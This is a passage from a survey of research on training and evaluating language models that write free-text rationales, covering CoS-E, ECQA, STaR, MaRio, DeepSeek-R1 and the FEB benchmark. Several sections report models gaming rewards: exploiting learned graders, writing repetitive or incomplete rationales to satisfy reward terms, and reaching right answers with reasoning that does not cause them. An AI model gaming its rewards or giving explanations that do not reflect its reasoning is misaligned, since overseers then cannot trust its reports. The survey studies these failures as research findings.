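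CoS-E has other problems besides nonsensical rationales. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted all 1,221 rationales in the development set of version 1.11 by whether they added background knowledge and whether they gave away the answer.

| | Gives away the answer | Doesn't give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 6.72% | 4.83% |
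| Adds none | 44.80% | 43.65% |

So 88% of the CoS-E rationales add no knowledge that would help someone understand the answer. Sun and colleagues also wrote empty rationales by turning each question into a statement with the answer filled in. They showed people 100 pairs and asked which rationale they would use to explain the answer to somebody without the background knowledge. People chose the CoS-E rationale in 3% of cases, the empty one in 5% and neither in 92%. With ECQA, they chose the human rationale in 73% of cases.

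Such judgments depend on what the raters compare. On the same 120 questions, raters found background knowledge in 30% of the CoS-E rationales when they saw them beside ECQA's, but in about 46% when they saw them beside rationales from a T5 model trained on CoS-E. They found it in 37.5% of T5's rationales. Narang and colleagues had instead found that raters preferred the model's rationales to the dataset's, but their model was about 50 times larger and their raters judged only whether a rationale supported the answer.

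ECQA has a subtler flaw. Its rationales always begin with the correct choice and then reject the others, so a model that reads them can find the answer from the sentence order. Sun and colleagues trained T5 to answer questions, adding rationales to the input for only 5% of the training questions. The model answered 93.94% of test questions correctly when ECQA's sentences were in their original order, but only 76.66% when they were shuffled.

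They also argue that good rationales help a model even when they don't reveal the answer. On the 59 CoS-E questions whose rationales add knowledge without giving the answer away, accuracy rose from 40.68% to 59.89% when T5 was trained with rationales for 5% of its questions instead of none. This comparison overstates the benefit, though, because the model trained without rationales did worse when it received them. Its accuracy on the full set fell from 57.00% to 46.11%. In the same comparison, accuracy rose by almost nine points on questions whose rationales neither add knowledge nor reveal the answer, so perhaps half of the 19-point gain comes from getting used to the format.

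### One reference and many good rationales

Even with a perfect dataset, generated rationales would be hard to score. The human rationale for the earlier hamburger question is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." A model might write "People eat out together to enjoy themselves", which is a better explanation but shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU score would be zero. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a bad time" would score very well. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that a dataset with one explanation per question unfairly penalises a model that gives a different good one. People also word their explanations differently from each other, and the 22.5 in the e-SNLI results above is the BLEU score of one person's explanations against other people's.

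These automatic measures agree only weakly with human ratings. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explaining answers about images, compared automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. The highest correlation was 0.293 out of a possible 1, and on one dataset BLEU had no significant correlation with the ratings. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), calls BLEU unsuitable and leaves automatic scoring as an open question.

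BLEU can agree closely with human ratings when explanations leave little room for variation. The correlation was 0.891 on *GLUCOSE* (2020), a dataset of explanations for events in short stories. *GLUCOSE* restricts its explanations to semi-structured rules and gives three references for each test item, and its raters were trained. But free-text rationales are useful because they don't have a fixed form, and most datasets have only one reference per item. Researchers have also tried learned measures. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) uses BLEURT because it was designed to model human judgments.

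### What learning to explain does to the answers

Training T5-Base to explain its answers made it less accurate on commonsense questions. *Investigating Self-Rationalizing Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2023) compares nine fine-tuned copies of the model, three for each of CoS-E v1.0, CoS-E v1.11 and e-SNLI. For each dataset, one copy learned only to answer, one to answer and highlight words, and one to answer and write a free-text rationale. On both versions of CoS-E, the answer-only copy was the most accurate, followed by the free-text copy and then the highlighting copy. On e-SNLI the differences were very small. This matches what Wiegreffe and colleagues had found, but it isn't a fully independent check because the 2023 study took most of its training settings from theirs.

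The loss may be due more to CoS-E's rationales, or to the small model, than to generating explanations. WT5-11B came within a point of the best earlier accuracy on CoS-E while also writing explanations. The researchers acknowledge that the 2023 experiments can't separate the effect of the task from that of its rationales.

They also found that the models overused common phrasings from their training data. In CoS-E v1.0, 4.2% of the human rationales follow the pattern "[answer] is the only [something] that...", compared with 46.3% of the generated ones. T5's circular rationale for the hamburger question follows this pattern. In e-SNLI, the pattern "a [something] is (or is not) a [something else]" appears in 11.7% of human rationales and 31.2% of generated ones. One likely cause is that the software always picked the most probable next word, which favours a common formula over many rarer phrasings.

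A model can also score well on an ordinary test set by using shortcuts, such as answering "contradiction" whenever the word "sleeping" appears, if the test pairs have the same bias as the training pairs. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested whether training with rationales makes models rely less on such shortcuts. They trained over 700 models, using two sizes each of T5, GPT-2 and BART (a text-generating model from Facebook), with 140 to 774 million weights. They used 1,000 to 100,000 e-SNLI examples for natural language inference and 1,000 to about 7,600 ECQA examples for commonsense questions. They trained each explaining model on every example twice, once with its rationale and once without, as the WT5 recipe allows.

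To find shortcuts, they looked for words that occur with one label far more often than chance would predict. A hypothesis that mostly repeats the premise's words was also a strong sign of entailment. They then picked out "hard" test pairs on which these shortcuts give the wrong answer, and added two challenge sets that other researchers had built for the purpose.

With little training data, rationales helped BART and GPT-2 on the inference task. The larger BART model, trained on 1,000 examples, gained 1.05 points on the full test set and 2.04 on the hard pairs, where it had scored 73.82% without rationales. When Ross and colleagues shuffled the rationales so that each explained a different pair, the model lost 2.51 points on the hard pairs. The gain therefore came from the content of the rationales, not merely from the extra text to learn.

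With more data, training with rationales tended to make models rely more on shortcuts, and most lost accuracy on the hard pairs. The main exception was the larger BART model. T5's results were mixed, but with any amount of data, both sizes did worse with rationales on HANS, a challenge set about misleading sentence structure. On commonsense questions, the changes were mostly small enough to be due to chance. Within each family, the larger model generally benefited more or lost less. It's therefore hard to predict the effect on WT5-11B, which had far more training data than any of these models but was also about 14 times larger than the largest.

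ECQA's full explanations, which judges had preferred to CoS-E's, were less useful for training than just the part that supports the right answer. Ross and colleagues trained the larger BART model on 1,000 questions with different parts of these explanations. The supporting part raised accuracy by 2.2 points from 48.3%, the full explanation lowered it by 2.3, and the refutations of wrong choices alone lowered it by 4.1. The longer texts still lowered accuracy when cut to the same maximum length. The researchers suggest that text about wrong choices is less relevant to the answer the model is learning to give.

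### New datasets and newer models

The transfer results for WT5 covered a handful of datasets. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*. They fine-tuned T5-Large, with about 770 million weights, and OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion, and tested them on 19 datasets not used in training. These covered natural language inference, fact-checking, and detecting summary statements that the original document doesn't support. All three tasks involve judging whether one text supports another, so a model can carry over much of what it learned.

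The researchers varied the source, number and selection method of the training examples. They counted examples per label, so 16 per label would mean 48 sentence pairs for a task with three labels. They conclude that a few annotated examples are enough to adapt a model to explain its answers on unfamiliar datasets. This goes further than the WT5 result, in which the model was trained on only 100 explanations but on the labels for the entire training set. It is also consistent with the work of Marasović and colleagues, who fine-tuned on 48 examples.

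The source of the examples mattered more than how the researchers selected them. GPT-3 wrote the explanations in one source, the fact-checking dataset e-FEVER, so the study did not rely only on human-written explanations.

Yang and colleagues also had people rate explanations from 13 of the models and compared the ratings with four automatic scores that need no reference text. The Acceptability score, produced by a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, matched the ratings most closely. By that score, models that predicted labels more accurately also tended to explain better, perhaps partly because a wrong answer is hard to justify acceptably.

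By 2026, researchers were often fine-tuning on rationales that other models had written. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a paper on detecting misinformation, uses three language models to write a rationale each for every one of 316,000 claims, producing almost 950,000 rationales, more than e-SNLI contains. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) uses a Google model to write rationales because its source datasets don't consistently include complete ones. The model is given the correct answer and asked to justify it, as the crowdworkers for e-SNLI were. *MUSE* (2026) uses a language model to extract rationales from scientific papers, so the original source is still human writing. A model acting as judge rated these rationales 4.84 out of 5 for coherence but only 2.83 for specificity.

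This work still uses parts of the WT5 recipe. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) fine-tunes a small video question-answering model on 900 examples with generated rationales, and puts one or two sentences of rationale after the answer. *CLSGen* (2026) instead uses two losses, as in the 2018 models of Camburu and colleagues. One trains the model to write an explanation followed by a label, and the other trains a separate classifier that reads the model's internal state before the model writes anything.

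People still write some explanations, but for a narrower purpose. In *FLEx* (2026), annotators read a model's chain of thought on questions it got wrong, identify the error and write an explanation that corrects it.

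## Training without human-written rationales

Many datasets have a correct answer for every question but no rationales, which are expensive to collect. Weak supervision trains a model to write rationales from an indirect signal, usually whether its answer was right. With every method of this kind, a model can write a bad rationale and still give the right answer, and training on that success makes the bad rationale more likely. On questions with five choices, a model that guesses will be right a fifth of the time, whatever reasons it gives.

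### The answer as the only signal

Latcinnik and Berant (2020), in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, trained a system on questions and answers alone. A generator reads the question, without the answer choices, and writes a few words. A classifier then uses those words to pick an answer. For a question $q$ with correct answer $a^*$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{c} \sim p_{\text{gen}}(c \mid q)}\left[\log p_{\text{QA}}(a^* \mid q, \hat{c})\right]$$

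where $\hat{c}$ is the text that the generator samples. The generator should therefore write whatever makes the classifier most confident in the correct answer.

Sampling makes the generator hard to train, as it does in any pipeline whose two parts are trained together. A small change in the generator's weights slightly shifts the probabilities of words, but the classifier receives only the sampled word, which either stays the same or switches to another. The gradient, which training uses to adjust each weight, therefore can't pass back to the generator.

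The researchers worked around this problem with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator. It adds random noise to the generator's score for each word and passes the highest-scoring word to the classifier, which amounts to sampling. To calculate the gradient, it treats that word as a blend of the whole vocabulary, weighted by the noisy scores. The blend changes smoothly with the scores, so the gradient can pass through it. The resulting updates are approximate because the classifier actually received a single word.

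A strong classifier that is also given the question can answer without using the generator's words. The two models could also learn to use words in ways unrelated to their ordinary meaning. To prevent this, Latcinnik and Berant used a very simple "similarity classifier" that is not given the question. It compares the generator's words with each answer choice and picks the choice whose words are most similar on average.

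The best version of this system passed on the generator's three most probable words and answered 58.0% of CommonsenseQA's development questions correctly. A comparable end-to-end model, which also processed the question and the choices separately but didn't have to pass information through words, scored 63.7%. A full end-to-end model that read the question and each choice together scored 71.0%. Reducing the information to three words therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and separating the question from the choices lowered it by another 7.

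The researchers recovered most of this loss by training the generator with the similarity classifier and a strong classifier together. The strong classifier reached 70.9% with five words from the generator and fell to 60.7% when they blanked out the words at test time. When they trained the generator with the strong classifier alone, it produced meaningless words, and the classifier scored 70.0% with or without them.

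The similarity classifier makes the prediction depend on the generated words, but it rewards words that resemble the answer. For "what would use a musical instrument?", where the answer is "orchestra", the generator wrote "band orchestra music concert sing", which lists guesses without giving a reason for any of them. The generated text can still show that a correct answer was lucky. When asked what a hostess who is good at her job would do with a smile, the generator wrote "dinner eat serve food meals", apparently treating the hostess as a waitress, but the system still chose "welcome guests" because the other choices were weak.

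### Rationales from other models and tasks

Distant supervision trains a model on text from other sources that is likely to suit the task. Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision*, used it for defeasible inference, in which new information, called an update, makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The rationale should explain why the update has that effect. For example, if some people are sightseeing and taking pictures, the update "They are at a resort" strengthens the hypothesis that they are on vacation.

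The researchers collected candidate rationales from five sources. They scored each by how confidently a classifier trained on e-SNLI predicted entailment for a strengthening update or contradiction for a weakening one, and kept the top 10%, about eight per example. Crowdworkers judged whether a sample of these explained the effect of the update.

| Source | How it produced rationales | Explanatory (strengthening updates) | Explanatory (weakening updates) |
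|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Completed prompts such as "The definition of … is" | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-2 with extra training on ConceptNet | Completed the same prompts | 2% | 3% |
| COMeT, a model of everyday causes and effects | Stated what usually precedes the hypothesis or follows the update | 15% | 8% |
| T5 trained on e-SNLI | Explained the example as ordinary inference | 63% | 64% |
| T5 trained on e-SNLI's highlighted words | Explained it from the key words only | 18% | 31% |

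By far the best source was trained on human rationales for a related task, so this method still depends on existing annotation, though it saves the cost of collecting more.

Brahman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL and BART-L, the large version of BART, on the collection. Given the correct label, BART-L wrote explanatory rationales for 47% of strengthening updates and 33% of weakening ones, while GPT2-XL did so for 2% and 4.5%. GPT2-XL nevertheless had the higher BLEU score (33.0, against 13.2 for BART-L), because BLEU compared the models' output with the rationales in the collection, which were mostly poor. Only 0.5% to 8.5% of the rationales from joint models, which also had to predict the label or write the update, were explanatory.

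Even BART-L's successes were mostly trivial. Almost all of the 160 explanatory rationales examined fitted a few templates, and 65% of those for strengthening updates merely stated that the update implies the hypothesis or vice versa. A model that is given the label can pick a matching template and fill in the blanks. One such attempt, for the resort example, was that being on vacation "is a rephrasing of resort".

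The filter was meant to exclude bad rationales, and crowdworkers judged 55% to 58% of BART-L's rationales factually correct with it, compared with 39.5% and 25% without it. But the filter is a classifier that detects signs of entailment, so it can accept a rationale that merely asserts the entailment.

### A model's own successful attempts

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", had a model produce its own training data. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and started from only ten CommonsenseQA questions with written rationales. One of the training questions was "How is a dog likely to communicate with another dog?", with the choices "reproduce", "bark", "do many things", "clone" and "jump up". The method works as follows:

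1. Put the ten worked examples into the model's input, add a training question, and let the model write a rationale and then an answer.
2. Keep the rationale if the answer is correct. GPT-J got the dog question wrong, so this attempt was no use for training.
3. Ask each failed question again with the correct choice marked as a hint. With "bark" marked, GPT-J wrote "Dogs bark to communicate with each other" and chose "bark".
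4. If the answer is now correct, keep the new rationale but delete the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
5. Fine-tune the original model on all the rationales kept in steps 2 and 4.
6. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

Without the hints, the model would never learn from questions it can't already answer. The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA's development questions.

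| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in its input | 36.6% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, about 30 times larger, fine-tuned on answers only | 73.0% |

Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR approximates a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. The gradient of the expected reward is

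$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its correct answer, and $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the model's rationale and answer. The first factor is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the rationale's content, so wrong attempts contribute nothing. When the answer is correct, training raises the joint probability of the rationale and the answer.

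Some bad rationales passed the filter. One question described a squirrel running up to its home and asked where a small dog was likely to be barking up. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was "tree". Hints make such rationales easier to produce, because the model only has to end on the marked choice. When asked where a town's courthouse usually is, GPT-J wrote about the location of a state's capital and concluded with the marked choice, "center of town".

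STaR relies on the assumption that rationales leading to right answers are better on average, and there is some evidence for this. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR, and they were 30% more likely to rank the rationale from after STaR higher. They were also 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to the human-written ones from CoS-E, but the researchers don't conclude that STaR's rationales are of human-level quality, because many of the CoS-E rationales are poor.

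Zelikman and colleagues also took the model's most probable output instead of sampling many varied attempts. When they tried more varied sampling in place of hints, more of the right answers came with wrong reasoning, and on addition problems the model's written working became nonsense. Filtering by answer is weakest on yes-or-no questions, where half of all guesses are right, and the researchers leave this as an open problem. They also acknowledge that STaR's rationales may still be post hoc, which checking the answer would not reveal.

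### Self-training when most answers are missing too

STaR needs the correct answer to every training question. In self-training, a model instead trains on its own labels for new examples, so researchers need another way to pick out good rationales.

Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, started with 100 examples per label, each labelled and explained by humans. They fine-tuned one T5-Base model to predict labels and another to explain a given label, and improved each by self-training. These two "teachers" generated labels and rationales for the rest of the training set. They then trained a joint model on the results, giving more weight to examples on which the teachers were more confident.

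Average accuracy on e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA rose from 63.5% with the initial examples alone to 69.3%, compared with 76.8% for training on the full human-labelled data. Most of this gain came from self-training, since a joint model that trained on its own output reached 68.1%. The separate teachers mattered more for the rationales, raising BLEU from about 15 to 20.7, close to the 21.5 of full training.

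The researchers were concerned that rationales might ignore the label, so they trained the explaining teacher with a penalty for being confident about what to write when the label was hidden. To test the effect, they forced each possible label on the joint model and checked whether its rationale changed. With the penalty, the model wrote a different rationale for every label on 88.7% of inputs, compared with 78.4% without the penalty and 72.6% for a joint model trained without the teachers. But a rationale can change with the label without being a good reason for it. The penalty barely improved how well the rationales helped another model guess the label, with a score of 7.88 compared with 7.62 without it.

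*ZARA* (Chen, Yen and colleagues, 2023) checks the rationale's plausibility instead. The researchers first had people judge rationales from a model fine-tuned on 48 examples. On ECQA, the answer was right 77% of the time when the rationale was plausible and 48% of the time when it wasn't. So a plausible rationale is a useful sign of a right answer, although the gap on e-SNLI was only 94% to 89%. A filter like STaR's would let through that 48% of implausible rationales, because their answers were right.

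Chen and colleagues judged plausibility automatically by turning each rationale into an inference problem. In one ComVE question, the model had to choose which statement makes less sense, driving a car to the gas station or driving a computer there. It chose the computer and gave the rationale "you can't drive a computer". The researchers made the rationale the premise and the chosen statement the hypothesis, then used three existing inference models to score how strongly the two contradict each other. They added the highest-scoring outputs to the training data and fine-tuned the model again.

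The model with 2.7 billion weights gained 2.1 to 4.7 points of accuracy on the four datasets. The smallest model, with 200 million weights, lost 1.9 points on ECQA but gained on the other three. Scores for the rationales rose almost exactly in step with accuracy, so the higher scores are weak evidence that the rationales themselves improved.

A convincing explanation for a wrong answer can also pass the plausibility check. In an ECQA question, Danny misses a flight because he stayed too long in "an object made for humans to relax in". The model answered "couch" and explained that a couch is such an object. People found this plausible, but the dataset's answer is "bed".

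### Rewards for the rationale itself

Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, tested whether checking answers is enough to improve rationales. They began with T5-Large copying rationales from GPT-3, then compared two ways of training it further. One repeatedly trained the model on its own outputs that had correct answers, as STaR does. The other, their method MaRio, also scored each rationale on three properties:

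- Plausibility is the score of VERA, a model trained to judge whether commonsense statements are true.
- Diversity measures how little the rationale repeats itself.
- Consistency is how much the rationale raises another model's probability for the correct answer.

MaRio sorts the model's outputs into groups by score and, during training, puts a marker for the group in front of each output. The model learns what quality each marker stands for, and researchers then use the markers for the best groups to get good rationales. The table compares the results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and QASC, a set of science questions.

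| Training | StrategyQA accuracy | StrategyQA plausibility | QASC accuracy | QASC plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's rationales only | 57.6% | 0.33 | 58.6% | 0.44 |
| Plus own outputs with correct answers | 61.6% | 0.34 | 57.8% | 0.39 |
| MaRio | 65.1% | 0.39 | 60.2% | 0.47 |

On StrategyQA, filtering by correct answers raised accuracy by four points but barely changed plausibility. The plausibility scores unfairly favor MaRio because VERA provided both the scores and MaRio's training signal, so human judgments are better evidence. On OpenBookQA, a third dataset, MaRio and the STaR-like method had nearly equal automatic scores, but annotators preferred MaRio's rationales on 70% of questions and the STaR-like method's on 23%.

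These rewards can have unintended effects. When the researchers added a reward for factual accuracy, as judged by another language model, the model learned to repeat safe statements. Its rationale for whether a snow leopard can swim was "The snow leopard is a cat", written twice. They added the diversity reward to stop the repetition, but the model then began to write incomplete rationales. The consistency reward measures how well a rationale supports the correct answer, even if the model gives a different answer, so it encourages good arguments rather than faithful explanations.

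### Reinforcement learning on correct answers

Since 2025, the most prominent use of answers as a training signal has been in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first version called R1-Zero that learned to reason without any example rationales. For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs. Each earned a reward for a correct final answer, which software could check, and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Training then compared each reward $r_i$ with the others:

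$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If $A_i$ is positive, training makes the whole output more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and all the outputs have the correct format. Then $A_i$ is about 1.7 for each right output and about −0.6 for each wrong one. Unlike STaR, this method learns from failures as well as successes. But a right answer gets the same $A_i$ whether the reasoning before it is sound or nonsense.

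During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the final R1 model's reasoning more readable, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is sound. DeepSeek chose not to have another neural network grade the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such graders.

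A later training stage also rewarded helpfulness, but only in the final summary that the user reads, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. None of the rewards measures whether that summary matches the chain of thought.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how this kind of training changes the reasoning of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 types of puzzle. They cut its reasoning short at every token and checked how much the probability of its final answer changed. On 19 of the 40 types, the answer depended less on the reasoning as training went on. They also tested whether another model could get the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. Scores on this test fell for 17 types, although a low score may partly mean that the reasoning leaves out what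 the question already says, as human rationales do.

The declines seem to have occurred because the model didn't need to reason on many of these puzzles. Where both measures ended up low, training it to answer directly worked about as well. On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the reasoning reliably became more important and easier to follow, so the declines may not carry over to problems that require long reasoning. Yu and colleagues also prevented them, either by fine-tuning on a small set of good reasoning examples first or by rewarding the two measures directly, with no loss of accuracy. Other researchers reward faithfulness itself.

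In chess, software can also check the reasoning for accuracy. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding only the final move improved a model's moves but increased the error in its win-rate estimates by up to 112% and reduced the consistency of its reasoning by up to 69%. Rewarding only answers in mathematics likewise raised accuracy but made the arithmetic in individual steps worse. The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model to write its reasoning in a fixed structure, so that software can extract, check and reward each claim. In chess, this reduced the win-rate error by up to 30% and made the reasoning almost fully consistent, without making the moves worse. However, the method requires claims that software can verify, and software cannot look up whether a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. Rationales with claims like this can be checked only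 by learned judges such as VERA, which a model can learn to exploit.

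## Getting rationales from a few examples

WT5 learned from the labels of a whole dataset even when only 100 examples came with explanations, and STaR needs the correct answers to thousands of questions. Writing a few dozen good rationales and using only those takes less annotation work. Researchers can fine-tune a fairly small model on them or put them into the prompt of a much larger one. Marasović and colleagues compared the two methods on the same four tasks.

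### The FEB benchmark

With so few examples, results depend heavily on which ones a researcher picks. Marasović and colleagues built the Few Explanations Benchmark (FEB) to average out this variation. It covers e-SNLI, ECQA, ComVE and SBIC. For each task, they drew 60 random splits of the data, each with 48 training examples and 350 test examples, and averaged the results. They balanced the training examples, with 16 for each of e-SNLI's three labels and 24 for each of the two possible answers in ComVE and SBIC. They did not do this for ECQA because its answer choices differ from question to question.

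They chose 48 because early trials showed that it was enough for the models to do at least slightly better than guessing on all four tasks. They also kept the training settings fixed, since tuning them would have required more labelled examples.

Each fine-tuned model learns to output "[answer] because [explanation]", so it is a joint model that generates the answer first and then the explanation. For the ComVE pair "The stove was cleaned with a cleaner" and "The stove was cleaned with a mop", the target output is "choice2 because a mop is too large to clean the stove".

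### Wording the task

A model can't learn much about an unfamiliar format from 48 examples, so it helps if the input resembles something from its earlier training. T5's original training included filling gaps in text and a range of labelled tasks, each with its own layout. Marasović and colleagues drew on these formats to design three types of prompt, which they tested on models with about 200 million weights.

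- **Infilling.** The input ends with a gap, the word "because" and another gap. The model fills the first with the answer and the second with the explanation. Accuracy averaged 54.1% over the four tasks.
- **Most similar T5 task.** The input copies the layout of the closest task from T5's training. For e-SNLI this is MultiNLI. SBIC has no close relative, so the researchers used a task about whether a sentence is acceptable English. Accuracy averaged 59.6%.
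- **Question answering.** Each task becomes a short question, such as "what is more nonsensical?", followed by the two statements. The model is UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with further training on many question-answering datasets. Accuracy averaged 62.8%.

The last result reflects a change of model as well as prompt. Ordinary T5 averaged 59.0% accuracy on the four tasks with a question-answering prompt, slightly below its 59.6% with prompts that imitated its own tasks. UnifiedQA's advantage therefore seems to come from its extra training. Most of the gain is on ComVE, where accuracy rose from 54.5% to 67.3%. On e-SNLI, UnifiedQA did slightly worse than T5, perhaps because the extra training displaced some of what T5 had learned about inference.

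Details of wording could matter more than the type of prompt. UnifiedQA labelled 40.7% of e-SNLI pairs correctly when the two sentences had no markers, but 75.0% when "premise:" and "hypothesis:" came before them. Adding a list of the possible labels lowered accuracy to 69.3%. On ComVE, accuracy was 52.5%, close to guessing, with the question "is choice2 more nonsensical?" and 67.3% with "what is more nonsensical?"

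### Smaller models compared with GPT-3

For the main comparison, the researchers used the best prompt for each task and three model sizes. They gave GPT-3 as many of the 48 examples as would fit in its input, each with the question followed by "Answer:" and "Reason:". They tried only one wording for GPT-3 and tested it on 18 examples per split instead of 350, because a single evaluation cost $1,050.

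Three annotators then rated each explanation's plausibility on the four-step scale from "no" to "yes", converted here to a scale of 0 to 100. Except on ECQA, they first had to pick the correct label, which checked that they understood the task. They saw the human rationale beside the generated one. For each model and task, they rated 360 explanations, all for questions that the model had answered correctly. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent, then plausibility.

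| Model | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE | SBIC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 200 million weights | 79.2 / 16.7 | 41.4 / 25.5 | 67.3 / 13.8 | 67.5 / 58.0 | 63.9 / 28.5 |
| Fine-tuned, 770 million | 84.8 / 32.7 | 57.2 / 30.3 | 81.3 / 25.6 | 71.1 / 61.8 | 73.6 / 37.6 |
| Fine-tuned, 2.8 billion ("3B") | 87.4 / 41.6 | 65.9 / 34.2 | 89.0 / 33.4 | 71.7 / 64.2 | 78.5 / 43.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, prompted | 65.4 / 42.4 | 60.6 / 45.1 | 74.0 / 42.2 | 74.2 / 72.7 | 68.6 / 50.6 |
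| Human rationales | – / 77.4 | – / 70.9 | – / 77.2 | – / 79.8 | – / 76.3 |

Among the fine-tuned models, both accuracy and plausibility rose with size on every task. GPT-3 did not fit this pattern, because its explanations were more plausible on average than the 3B model's, but it was less accurate on three of the four tasks, including by 22 points on e-SNLI. A model can therefore answer more accurately than another while giving less plausible explanations. The e-SNLI comparison slightly favors the 3B model, since T5 had already been trained on a very similar inference dataset.

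GPT-3's average lead of seven points in plausibility is less secure than it looks. On e-SNLI the lead is only 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. The ratings also exclude explanations of wrong answers, and GPT-3 gave more wrong answers than the 3B model. If those explanations count as zero, a rough calculation (accuracy multiplied by plausibility) gives averages of 35.1 for GPT-3 and 33.7 for the 3B model, which removes most of the lead. Which system is better depends on whether someone wants good reasons for the correct answers, or as many questions as possible with both a correct answer and a good reason.

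The annotators also disagreed, especially on ECQA. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.12 for GPT-3's ECQA explanations, so the score of 45.1 is a weak basis for any conclusion.

Marasović and colleagues also used BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar a generated explanation is to the human one. It compares BERT's internal representations of the words, so a paraphrase can still score well. They set the score to zero whenever the answer was wrong, so it follows accuracy closely. Dividing by accuracy gives the average score for correct answers alone. On e-SNLI this was 0.90 for the smallest model and 0.91 for GPT-3, although their human plausibility ratings were 16.7 and 42.4. BERTScore hardly distinguished explanations that most annotators rejected from those that many accepted.

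### Why the averages hide differences between labels

The SBIC scores in the table look much better than the others, mainly because half the rated posts are inoffensive and share a single stock rationale. Even the smallest model scored 94.6 on these posts, compared with 94.7 for humans.

For offensive posts, the model must name the implied stereotype. Plausibility scores on these posts were 21.4, 27.2 and 33.8 for the three fine-tuned models, 52.6 for GPT-3 and 64.9 for people. If the SBIC score counts only these posts, average plausibility over the four tasks falls most for the smallest model, from 28.5 to about 19. It falls from 43.4 to about 36 for the 3B model, from 50.6 to about 46 for GPT-3, and from 76.3 to about 73 for people.

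The e-SNLI scores also vary by label.

| Label | 3B model | GPT-3 | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 27.1 | 27.1 | 63.5 |
| Neutral | 46.8 | 66.0 | 87.9 |
| Contradiction | 50.9 | 43.8 | 82.5 |

Entailment was hard to explain for both the models and the crowdworkers, and increasing model size from 770 million to 175 billion parameters did not help. GPT-3 was much better than the 3B model at explaining neutral pairs and somewhat worse at explaining contradictions. These differences largely cancelled out, so the two models nearly tied on e-SNLI as a whole.

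### More examples are not always better

Yang and colleagues used the same four-step scale when they had people rate explanations on unfamiliar datasets. T5-Large scored 67.9 after training on 64 e-SNLI examples per label and 67.8 after training on the full dataset. OLMo-7B scored 64.3 with 128 examples per label but only 40.8 with the full dataset. The researchers suspect that so much training on one dataset made OLMo lose abilities it had before.

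These scores aren't comparable with the much lower 32.7 that a model of T5-Large's size got on e-SNLI in FEB, because the two studies used different test data and raters. FEB's annotators also saw a human rationale for comparison, which may have made them stricter.

### Asking GPT-3 only for the reason

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 each question with its gold label and asked it only to explain the label. This makes GPT-3 a post hoc explainer, which goes from input and output to rationale (IO→R). For natural language inference, each example in the prompt gives the premise, the hypothesis phrased as a question, the words "true, false, or neither?", the label, the word "why?" and an explanation. The new pair follows the same format but stops after "why?", and GPT-3 writes the explanation. Given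 the premise that a dog carries an object in the snow and the hypothesis that a dog is asleep in its dog house, GPT-3 wrote "A dog cannot carry something while asleep".

The researchers supplied the label because, in pilot studies, they found it hard to judge an explanation on its merits when they disagreed with the answer. Rating explanations only for questions that a model gets right, as Marasović and colleagues did, avoids this problem but may make the model's explanations look better than they are, since those questions are probably easier.

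They used 250 test questions for each dataset. For each question, they drew a new set of 8 to 24 examples for the prompt from a pool of 115. Three crowdworkers then compared GPT-3's explanation with the crowdsourced one in the dataset. The table shows how often they preferred GPT-3's explanation, then how often they preferred the crowdsourced one. The rest were ties.

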